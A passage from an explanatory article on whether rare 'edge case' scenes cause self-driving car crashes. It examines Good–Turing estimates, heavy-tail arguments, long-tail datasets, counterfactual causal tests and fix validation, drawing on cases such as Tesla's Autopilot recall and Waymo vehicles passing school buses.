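All these figures depend on how scenes are grouped into kinds. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case. The scene has many precedents if it is classified only by the presence of a child, but it may have none if the clothing and lights are included. In a hypothetical example, reviewers could sort the same 10,000 scenes in several ways and get different but plausible results.

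| Reviewers sort by | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next scene is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 30 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Type and position | 400 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Type, position, colour, weather and light | 6,000 | 4,500 | 45% |

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors in *Blind-Spot Mass*. Dividing 14 activities into 44 and then 78 states raised the share of the data in states with too few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell in states with fewer than five examples. They got a similar result from hospital admissions but did not test driving data, so the percentages don't carry over to cars.

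A reasonable approach is to put scenes in separate categories only when the software treats them differently. In the invented Autoware replay, the trailer's orientation affected the software's response but its colour hardly did, so an investigator should categorise scenes for that software by orientation. The investigator should fix the categories before counting, so that nobody can add details afterwards to make the crash look unique.

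Good–Turing also assumes that observations are independent. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. If reviewers count the collisions as two scenes, that kind of scene no longer appears only once and the estimate falls, even though the fleet has encountered only one such pickup. Reviewers should count each event once, no matter how many cars recorded it.

### The heavy-tail argument

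*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In each world, a developer tests for a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between encounters with one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
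| Kinds met during testing | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all once |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

The second world has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds are so numerous that together they make up much of the total. Testing there turns up about 1,000 surprises, and fixing them all makes the car only 1% safer. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman calls this cycle of testing and repair "drive/fail/fix" and doubts that it can make a car acceptably safe if the tail is heavy.

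The number of surprises is the same in both cases, but a developer could tell them apart with the Good–Turing estimate. With 100 kinds, almost none of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of them would be, so the estimate would be about 99%.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, consider a developer that has collected 100 million miles of road data. An event that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those data. If many such events exist, the fleet will often encounter one of them. Koopman and Wagner add that finding enough of the unknown hazards before release may cost more than any developer can afford.

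Researchers haven't settled whether real roads are like the second world, and Koopman's own slide on the heavy tail has a question mark in its title. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that a power law describes the variation in how both people and automated cars drive, especially at the extremes. Under a power law, extreme behaviour is much more common than under a bell curve. This supports part of Koopman's picture, but the finding is about how far behaviour strays from normal, not about kinds of scene.

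The argument also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. If each repair also covered 49 similar kinds, the 1,000 repairs would remove about half of the total, and surprises would come every two million miles instead of every 1.01 million. The heaviness of the tail therefore depends partly on how well the software generalises.

Koopman and Wagner worked at Edge Case Research, which sold testing tools, so they had a commercial interest in the problem. Koopman's recent proposals rely less on testing. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) argues that there are too many edge cases to train on them all and recommends human helpers. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman accepts that foundation models (large networks trained on very broad data) might handle more rare cases, but does not expect them alone to make robotaxis acceptably safe soon.

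### The curse of rarity

Koopman's argument concerns scenes that developers have not recorded. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare scenes are hard to learn from even when recordings exist, because most of the data contain almost no information about the dangerous event. They distinguish this problem from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the data needed grow exponentially with the number of variables.

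At each training step, the training program averages over a batch of examples to estimate how to adjust the network. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that carry information about the dangerous event. The rest contribute nothing useful on average, but each adds random noise. Liu and Feng prove that

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \geq \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}}{\rho},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ is the variance of the estimate when every example counts and $\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}$ is the variance when the program ignores the ordinary ones. If $\rho$ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large, and averaging it away takes at least a million times as many examples.

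The proof assumes that an ordinary example is as noisy as a rare one. Liu and Feng think this is most plausible early in training. The assumption is probably less accurate later, because a network that already handles ordinary scenes well needs little further adjustment for them.

The obvious remedy is to train mainly on the rare examples, but someone must first identify them. According to Liu and Feng, the network must be trained on near misses, in which the car's response worked, as well as crashes. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly uneventful driving.

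A maker can truthfully say it had 1,000 recordings of broadside trailers even if its network learned little from them, so the sampling weights matter as well as the count.

### What public data sets count

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents 1,500 road images containing 5,937 unusual objects in 34 classes. Most of the images came from ONCE, a Chinese data set of a million scenes. An automatic filter discarded nearly 90% of the ONCE scenes, and people then kept 1,057 of the rest, or about 0.1% of the original million.

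To qualify for CODA, an object had to block the car's path or be about to. It also had to fall outside a list of six common classes, such as cars and pedestrians, or be an unusual example of one of them. The list, which Li and colleagues took from another data set, has no class for traffic cones or barriers. Objects of that sort make up most of CODA. Drivers pass them every day, so they count as unusual only because the list leaves them out.

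The 0.1% also depends on the filter, which removed objects that overlapped too much with background such as buildings and trees. The strictest overlap setting that Li and colleagues tried would have kept only 308 of the 1,057 scenes. The filter also removed anything that a detector recognised as a common object, so it would have discarded an odd vehicle that the detector classified as a car with high confidence. Nobody reviewed the discarded scenes, so the true share may be higher.

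Waymo's long-tail data set has similar problems. Xu and colleagues searched for 11 categories of scene. Their criteria include cyclists losing control and animals on the road, but also motorway merging and complicated interactions at stop signs. To compare their data set with others, they had Google's Gemini model score the rarity of each scene from 0 to 100. They told it to consider complexity and risk as well as unusual features, so the score doesn't measure how often a scene occurs.

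Xu and colleagues' final share is 0.03% of miles. If those miles came in 20-second pieces at 25 mph, a car would meet one such scene about every 460 miles. This share can't be compared with CODA's 0.1%, which is a share of images. The size of Waymo's data set is also uncertain, because Xu and colleagues give it as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to 22 hours.

How often a scene appears in a public dataset is a poor guide to how often it appeared in a company's training data. Waymo chose its public segments from a much larger private database, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were a random sample of its long-tail recordings, a scene absent from all 4,021 could still, by the rule of three, make up about 0.075% of those recordings. In a private collection of a million clips, that would be about 750 examples. Another company's data would also differ in cities,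 sensors and labels.

Public data can help estimate how often cars encounter a scene, provided that the cars recorded continuously and on similar roads. CODA is unsuitable for this because it consists of selected images, only 9% of them taken at night. An investigator still needs the maker's records or indirect evidence to learn what a particular network was trained on.

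## Deciding whether rarity caused the crash

A scene can be rare both on the road and in the training data without its rarity having caused the crash. Anyone who blames a crash on an edge case is relying on four premises:

1. The scene was rare.
2. The system had learned from too few examples of it.
3. That shortage produced the error that led to the crash.
4. More examples would have prevented the crash.

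### Evidence for the four premises

To show that a scene was rare, an investigator needs to define the kind of scene first and then estimate how often vehicles encounter it, because almost any scene is rare when described in enough detail. For example, Koopman quotes an internal Cruise discussion in which staff called it unreasonable to expect another car to speed up, hit a pedestrian and flip her into the robotaxi's lane.

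Even a sensible category may have too little data to show how rare it is. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) gives no rate for pickups towed at an angle, but the company had driven over 10 million driverless miles by then, according to its *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). One such pickup in 10 million miles gives a 95% confidence interval from one per 1.8 million miles to one per 400 million. Those rates cover only pickups that the cars hit, because nobody has published how many they passed safely.

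To show that the system had too few examples of a scene, investigators need a dated inventory of the training data or a search of that data for near matches. The count alone doesn't establish how many examples would have been enough, because a network can handle some scenes it has never encountered and fail on others after thousands of examples. Inferring the shortage from the crash is circular, because the shortage is supposed to explain the crash.

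Usually only the maker can run the experiment needed to show that a shortage of training examples caused the error. Engineers train several copies of the network on the original data and several more on the same data plus extra examples, then replay the crash through all of them. They need several copies of each because training involves random choices, so two networks trained on identical data can score a difficult object differently. Suppose five copies trained on the original data give a broadside trailer scores between 0.18 and 0.27, and five trained with 500 more trailers give it scores between 0.55 and 0.70. If the detection threshold is 0.35, only the second group would detect the trailer, which would be strong evidence that the shortage mattered. If the scores barely change, the cause may be poor labels or a sensor that captured too little of the trailer.

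Better detection doesn't always prevent a crash, so testing the last premise requires simulating the whole car. Ford's cruise control would have ignored a stopped car at motorway speed even if the camera had recognised it correctly. The premise can also be true when missing examples are only part of the explanation. In Tempe, more training on people walking beside bicycles might have kept the pedestrian's label steady and prevented the crash. But the rule that discarded her tracking history whenever the label changed would have remained, and could have failed on the next object that was hard to classify.

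Even if all four premises are true, the crash may not have been excusable. The maker might have prevented it without new examples by disabling the feature on that road or programming the car to brake for anything solid.

### Testing the rival explanations

Five other causes recur in the crashes investigated so far. Each has a counterfactual test, in which the investigator changes one thing and works out whether the crash would still have happened.

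| Rival cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker never designed the function for the scene | Put an ordinary object in the same position, moving the same way | The car still fails |
| A high threshold, chosen to avoid false braking | Lower the threshold, then run the same setting on ordinary driving | The car stops in time without much more false braking |
| Use outside the operational design domain | Assume the feature had refused to switch on | The crash depended on the automation being in control |
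| An inattentive driver | Assume a driver who was watching and reacts in 1.5 seconds | The driver stops or steers clear |
| Weak safety management | Add one specific practice that the company lacked | The practice changes an identifiable event before the crash |

Lowering a threshold is informative only if someone also measures the side effects, such as extra false alarms. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed its one-second suppression of braking and reported no increase in false alarms, according to the NTSB. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence about city driving at 45 mph.

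The operational design domain test does not prove that keeping the automation off would have prevented a crash. Joshua Brown's Tesla already used road data to restrict itself before the Williston crash. The NTSB found that on a road without a central divider, the car kept its speed to 5 mph above the limit. Tesla could have used road data to keep Autopilot off as well. If it had, Autopilot would not have been involved in the crash and Brown would probably have been watching the road, but a driver steering by hand can also hit a crossing truck.

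When a change targets driver inattention, it matters whether it affects what the driver looks at or only what the car measures. In the Culver City crash, the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. According to the NTSB, a later version of Autopilot gave its first alert after two minutes at the speeds the car was traveling. That version would have alerted the driver about 100 seconds before impact, but the driver could have reset the timer by touching the wheel and then continued eating breakfast.

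Safety management is the hardest to test because it affects so many decisions. The investigator should therefore test a specific practice rather than "a better safety culture". After the Tempe crash, Uber fitted a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Such a camera would very probably have sounded a chime before the car reached Herzberg, although nobody can be sure the operator would have kept looking up.

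### When several causes are true together

The steps of a driving system work in series, so one failed step can be enough to prevent the car from braking. But the software, the driver and any separate emergency braking system work in parallel, so a crash usually requires all of them to fail. This difference affects what a counterfactual test can show.

Let $P$ mean that perception missed the object, $T$ that a threshold would have blocked braking anyway, and $H$ that the human didn't intervene. In a simple case,

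$$\text{crash} = (P \text{ or } T) \text{ and } H.$$

Suppose the driver was inattentive, perception missed the object, and a threshold would have blocked the brakes even if the object had been detected. An attentive driver would have prevented the crash. Repairing only perception would not, because of the threshold, and repairing only the threshold would leave the object undetected. An investigator who changes one thing at a time would therefore name the driver as the only cause. But repairing perception and the threshold together would also prevent the crash, so the investigator should name the software as a cause too.

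One-at-a-time tests are therefore biased towards blaming the driver, because a driver can make up for several software failures at once. They also understate the role of a shortage of examples when a rule later in the chain would have failed anyway. Investigators should test combinations, at least for any two steps that the logs show to be abnormal.

### The tests applied to six crashes

In the table, "established" means that logs, tests, official findings or a company's own account support the cause. "Inferred" means that the cause fits the evidence but nobody has tested it publicly. "No" means that the evidence points against it.

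| Possible cause | Williston | Culver City | Tempe | Cruise drag | Towed pickup | Xiaomi SU7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Shortage established, effect inferred | Unknown | Inferred | Unknown | Inferred | Unknown |
| Not designed for the scene | Established | Inferred | Established | Established for the first impact | Unknown | Established for emergency braking |
| Threshold against false braking | Inferred | Inferred | Established, mainly for severity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
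| Outside the design domain | Established | No | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Inattentive driver | Established | Established | Established | No driver | No driver | Unknown |
| Weak safety management | Unknown | Unknown | Established | Inferred | Unknown | Unknown |

Nobody has shown that a shortage of training examples caused any of these crashes. The Williston crash comes closest, because the sides of trailers were not a target in the training images. But that shortage and the failure to brake may both have resulted from the same decision to design the product only for rear-end collisions.

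In the Culver City case, Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent classification. This supports the suspicion about the fire engine's angle but is not a test of it. In Tempe, Uber had set no limits on testing at night, so a person crossing in the dark was within the conditions it had chosen for testing.

Some of the unknowns reflect what investigators were asked to do. The lawyers whose report Cruise filed excluded the company's safety processes from their review, and Exponent did the same in its technical analysis, so the lack of a finding on safety management isn't evidence that the management was good. Five of the six entries in the Xiaomi column are unknown, so that crash is almost useless as evidence for or against the edge-case argument until the full log is public.

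The five rival explanations also leave out ordinary mistakes, such as the mislabelled lane edge on the map that helped set the Cruise car moving with the pedestrian underneath it.

### What crashes in general look like

These six crashes became well known because they were deadly, strange or both, so they are weak evidence of how often rare scenes cause crashes. Uber's records from September 2016 to March 2018 help correct for this. The NTSB found that Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves in that period. Other vehicles ran into the test cars in 33 of them, 25 times from behind and eight times by sideswiping. Pedestrians vandalised stopped cars in two more. In another, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

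Only the last of the 37 crashes clearly involved an odd object that the car failed to avoid. The test car hit a bent bollard that leaned out of a bicycle lane into its path. Other software errors may have contributed to the 25 rear-end crashes, because a car that brakes for no good reason is more likely to be hit from behind. A count by crash type doesn't show why the car slowed.

More than half of the 467 crashes on which NHTSA based its conclusions about Autopilot involved a loss of grip or the driver accidentally switching off Autopilot's steering. Neither depends on an unfamiliar object. The published analysis doesn't sort the other crashes by how unusual the obstacle was.

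Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They matched crashes from similar circumstances and looked for features that were more common in one group. Crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems were generally less likely than human crashes in similar scenarios, but they were more likely at dawn or dusk and during turns, with ratios of 5.25 and 1.98 respectively.

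Dusk comes every day and cars turn at most junctions, so the weak spots that Abdel-Aty and Ding found are not long-tail scenes. But the ratios are easily misread as danger per mile. In an invented and simplified version of their comparison, 18% of the automated cars' crashes happen at dawn or dusk, against 4% of the human drivers' crashes. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{0.18/0.82}{0.04/0.96} \approx 5.3.$$

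Automated cars might produce this ratio because they drive poorly at dusk, or because they do far more of their driving then. A study that starts from crashes can't separate these explanations without mileage for each time of day. The data also predate most of today's driverless driving.

Waymo publishes the mileage needed for such comparisons. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same cities. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

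The comparison is good evidence that the cars handle common scenes well, though the result depends partly on a correction to human crash counts for unreported crashes. It covers ordinary streets, so it isn't evidence about Waymo's later failures at motorway roadworks. The distance is also too short to determine the death rate, because at the national rate human drivers would cause an average of only about 0.6 deaths over it.

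A system with a low average crash rate can still have a serious weakness in a rare scene. At the rate Cruise estimated for the fault behind the dragging, 56.7 million miles would bring about 0.6 to 6 dangerous collisions, too few to noticeably raise an otherwise low average.

NHTSA's crash reports cover more companies but don't include miles driven. Its older summaries also need careful reading. For example, the document that closed the Williston investigation describes Brown's death, but its table of failure reports lists no crashes or fatalities.

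### What makers and their critics conclude

Manufacturers usually answer questions about one crash with their overall record. Fortune (2019) reported that after the Culver City findings, Tesla said its quarterly data showed that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". That comparison mixes different kinds of road. Suppose that cars crash 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and 0.6 times elsewhere, with or without Autopilot. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 40% of other miles are on motorways, the overall rate is 0.24 with Autopilot and 0.44 without it, even though Autopilot makes no difference on either kind of road.

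Waymo's safety comparison is stronger because its researchers try to compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads. But a good average doesn't show that a car handled a particular scene well, or explain why it crashed.

The NTSB mostly avoids the question of rarity. Its Tempe report accepts that identifying objects is hard for any automated system and that a system under development will make mistakes. It faults Uber for not adding layers of protection against those mistakes. Uber had disabled one such layer, the Volvo's emergency braking, because it could interfere with Uber's own system. After the crash, Uber solved this engineering problem by changing the frequency of its own radars and working with Volvo on which system should have priority, and it left the Volvo braking switched on.

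The probable cause in the NTSB's summary of the Tempe crash leaves out the software's changing labels for the pedestrian, so it is less useful to anyone trying to learn about software. The Board is probably right about what would have prevented the most harm, but its finding doesn't test whether the rarity of the scene caused the crash.

Koopman goes further than the NTSB in criticising the design. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car, so the car had done what its design allowed. Koopman calls this problem a functional insufficiency, meaning the design was inadequate for the situation. The term is useful because a search for faults would miss such problems.

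The usual reply is that nobody could have foreseen the sequence. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman points out that Exponent also listed the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane as a contributing factor. Both findings can be true if the danger was predictable but the exact path was not.

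Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, doubts that more examples would be enough. Cummings argues in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2023) that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors, and that statistical estimates are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. Cummings later testified against Tesla in the Benavides case.

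The point about code fits much of the evidence, including Uber's discarded histories and Cruise's rule for pulling over. It is also more hopeful, because a company can correct a rule in every car at once. The point about judgement is harder to assess. Waymo's results suggest that learned systems can drive well on average without anything like human judgement, but ordinary scenes dominate that average, so it doesn't show how the systems cope with the strangest ones. The retraining experiment could test Cummings's doubt in each crash. If the networks retrained with extra examples still failed, or handled only near copies of the trailers that engineers had added, Cummings would have a strong case that the missing examples were not the real problem.

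## Checking whether a fix covers more than the scene that crashed

A network retrained on more examples of trailers may stop the car for the trailer in the crash recording but still miss one that is lower or parked at another angle. A manufacturer's statement that its new software would have avoided a crash is therefore weak evidence that the software will prevent the next one.

### From one recording to a new release

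Suppose a car has hit a fire engine parked diagonally across its lane at dusk. Developers usually start work on a fix by searching the fleet's recordings for similar scenes. If they search with the neural network that failed, they may miss the fire engines it confused with signs. They may also overestimate how varied the clips are, because 500 clips from 20 incidents show only about 20 fire engines.

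Annotators then label the clips. If their instructions define an emergency vehicle by its flashing lights, they will label a fire engine with its lights off as an ordinary lorry, and the software may respond differently to lorries than to emergency vehicles.

Next, the developers retrain the network, write a rule or do both. Training tends to pick up whatever cue separates the examples most easily. If nearly every fire engine in the added examples is red and flashing, the network may learn to detect red flashes and improve very little on a yellow engine with its lights off. A rule to slow down for flashing lights would also miss that engine, but an engineer can spot the problem by reading the rule.

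Developers replay the crash to see whether the car now brakes. This is the easiest test to pass, because they have often added the crash recording to the new training data. They should keep that recording and every other clip from the same incident out of the training data.

Developers also check whether the fix has caused new errors by running the software on ordinary driving scenes and earlier failures. This should reveal, for example, whether the car now brakes for every red lorry on the hard shoulder. But if developers test on the same scenes before each release, they gradually tune the software to those scenes.

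Finally, makers release the software to a few cars and then to the rest. A trial on 5% of a fleet can expose a common new error within days, but those cars will probably not meet a fire engine stopped diagonally. Makers therefore rely on reports from the road as well, and may need several attempts to fix a problem. Tesla released six updates to Smart Summon before NHTSA closed its investigation, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*. The agency had reports of about 100 crashes and no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). It closed the case because the crashes were few and minor, so the closure doesn't show that the cars now detect every gate.

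Tesla's unexpected braking is a more encouraging example. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and incident reports fell from 300 when NHTSA opened its investigation to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). Some owners may have stopped reporting the problem, but that is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

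### A test plan for a stopped fire engine

To find out whether the repair covers variants of the crash, testers can vary the scene systematically.

| Factor | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Angle to the lane | 0, 15, 30, 45 and 90 degrees | 5 |
| Emergency lights | Off, steady, flashing red, flashing red and white | 4 |
| Time of day | Noon, low sun, dusk, night | 4 |
| Car's speed | 20 to 70 mph in steps of 10 | 6 |
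| Cut-out | None, or the vehicle ahead reveals the fire engine when it is 4, 3 or 2 seconds away | 4 |

These values give

$$5 \times 4 \times 4 \times 6 \times 4 = 1{,}920$$

combinations. The same car can pass a scene once and fail it the next time, so suppose that testers run each combination ten times. At 15 minutes a run, a test track would need 600 eight-hour days. Adding four kinds of weather, three road curvatures, three positions in the lane and five models of fire engine raises the total to 345,600 combinations. A simulator could run them all, but angle and speed vary continuously, and every new factor multiplies the total again. At some point the testers have to sample.

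One way to avoid testing all 1,920 combinations is to choose runs so that every pair of values from two different factors occurs together at least once. With six speeds and five angles, this takes at least 30 runs, and a good design needs few more. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found in 2004 that most failures in several conventional software systems depended on only one or two factors, but this may not hold for a neural network. Suppose the car fails only when the fire engine is at 30 degrees, flashing red, at night, after a two-second cut-out, at 50 mph or more. Only three combinations meet all these conditions, and a plan that covers every pair can easily miss them.

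Testers should therefore add a random sample, though a sample of 300 combinations would have only about a 40% chance of including any of those three. If the car passes all 300, the rule of three puts the share of failing combinations below about 1%, which still allows up to 19 failing combinations. Where the car fails, testers should try values closer to the failure. For example, if it passes at 15 degrees and fails at 30, they could test 20 and 25.

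Testers also need to decide beforehand what counts as a pass. At 70 mph, a car that first sees an obstacle two seconds away has about a quarter of a second to start braking hard if it is to stop in time, so impact speed may be a fairer measure there than whether the car stops. The tests also need scenes in which the car should *not* brake hard, such as a fire engine parked beside the road, because software that brakes for everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

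Some scenes must stay hidden from the developers, ideally with a separate team that tells them only the scores. The team should hold back whole groups, such as all scenes with one model of fire engine or all recordings from one city, because a clip filmed a second after a training clip is nearly identical to it. If a fix raises the pass rate from 60% to 98% on the scenes the developers used, but only from 60% to 71% on the hidden ones, most of the improvement is specific to the scenes they used. Once developers have studied a hidden scene to correct a failure, the team has to replace it with a new one.

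### Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after NHTSA investigated Autopilot crashes. All five parts of the recall changed how Autopilot supervises the driver, not how the cars detect obstacles. Such a fix could in principle cover scenes nobody has thought of, since an attentive driver can brake for an object the software has never learned to recognize.

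NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists Tesla's changes. Tesla enlarged the attention warning on some models and increased monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on. It made the attention requirements stricter near traffic controls off the highway and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added an optional setting that makes the car slow noticeably if the driver accidentally switches off the steering.

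The closer monitoring after activation addresses the Delray Beach crash, in which Jeremy Banner switched on Autosteer only about ten seconds before hitting the trailer. The stricter requirement near traffic controls might not have applied there, since the stop sign at that junction faced the truck. Drivers could still use Autopilot on such roads.

NHTSA began reviewing the remedy for Tesla recall 23V838 on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy, and worrying results from the agency's own tests. In nine of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In six, the car lost grip, and in five, the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering.

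All three types of crash were therefore still happening, but the count doesn't show whether they had become less frequent. An underlying average of anywhere from 12 to 31 crashes could plausibly produce a count of 20 by chance. The crashes also happened over one winter and early spring, when more roads are wet. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separated into cars with and without the remedy, which would allow a comparison of crash rates. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent.

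NHTSA's tests are more direct evidence. With the cabin camera covered, testers found that the remedy didn't change when the warnings began. This doesn't rule out an improvement when the camera can see the driver. Owners of cars already on the road had to choose the new steering setting themselves, and the testers could change it while driving. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall, one for aquaplaning crashes and one for high-speed collisions in turn lanes.

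NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had the remedy by January 2026. This figure measures only installation. NHTSA seems not to have published a conclusion about the remedy's effect by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the review began.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta turned out of a driveway, went around the front of a stopped bus and passed its stop arm. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked the driveway and the car could not see the lights or the sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October. Waymo's system was driving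 about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

Waymo's engineers then found another cause. The company's software had long included features to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that, after this change, the software could wrongly calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus, and the car would then drive on.

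The old features and the new prediction method may each have been safe on their own. The problem appeared in how planning used the predictions, so a test that scored only their accuracy could have missed it. More images of school buses would not have corrected it.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated its fleet so that its vehicles would prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. It reported no collisions and 12 related traffic citations, all from before the update was complete. In a 24 November email, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced one on 5 December. It said its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*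 (2025).

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports five violations after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars had not yet received it. A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence. The district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute.

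In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed. Testing several makes of bus made sense if the cars were failing to recognise the lights, but a test in a parking lot leaves out much of what happens on a busy road.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turn lane. Other vehicles drove past the bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out.

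The November update could have worked as intended and still not have prevented the January failure, which came from a remote agent's answer. The recall concerned a planning priority, and in Atlanta, by Waymo's account, the car's view was blocked. A useful test of the repair would therefore have to vary the view, the traffic and the remote agent's reply as well as the bus. It could also require the car to check its own camera images before acting on a "No".

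#### Did the violations become rarer?

Austin's school district had counted 19 Waymo violations by late November and 24 by mid-January. The first 19 occurred over about 13 school weeks, and the next five over four or five school weeks, excluding holidays. At the earlier rate, the second period would have had six or seven violations, and chance would produce five or fewer about a third of the time. These counts show no clear improvement, although they can't rule out a modest one, especially if Waymo was running more cars by then.

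They also don't show that Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers, who pass Austin's stopped buses a little over 7,000 times a year, because that comparison needs the number of buses each group encountered. A school police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that ticketed drivers tend not to reoffend. A ticket can prevent repeat violations by a driverless fleet only if the developers find the cause of the first one.

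On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the remedy covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the update. This shows that the remedy didn't end the violations, but their rate may still have fallen. In an invented example, cars illegally pass three school buses a week for nine weeks before the update and one a week for 30 school weeks after it. That makes 27 violations before the update and 30 after it, so most come after the update even though the rate has dropped by two thirds.

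Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total count is confidential and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. If Waymo's cars in Austin had kept receiving about one citation per school week, it would be practically impossible for them to go some 20 school weeks without one by chance. If Waymo's statement is complete, it is good evidence that something improved after the original remedy. The improvement might have been in the software, the training of remote staff or where the cars drove at school times. However, a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation. NHTSA's review and the NTSB's investigation were both still open in November.

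### What ISO 21448 asks about unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for systems that can be dangerous even when no part breaks, divides scenarios by whether the maker knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The maker has to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

For known hazards, the maker identifies the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, changes the design or restricts the car's use, and tests the result. The maker also has to search for unknown hazards, for example with road driving, randomised simulation and expert analysis. It sets a limit on acceptable risk and a target for enough testing to support a claim that the car meets that limit. After release, it has to monitor the cars and respond to new hazards.

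In these terms, the crash with the diagonal fire engine turns an unknown hazard into a known one. A fix that passes a replay of the crash deals with that scenario, but its variants stay unknown until someone tests them. The standard doesn't set one numerical risk limit for all makers, so two companies can follow it and accept different levels of risk. An outsider who hears that a car complies should ask what limit the maker chose, how it searched for unknown hazards, and whether it repeated the search after the last major update.

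### Generated scenes

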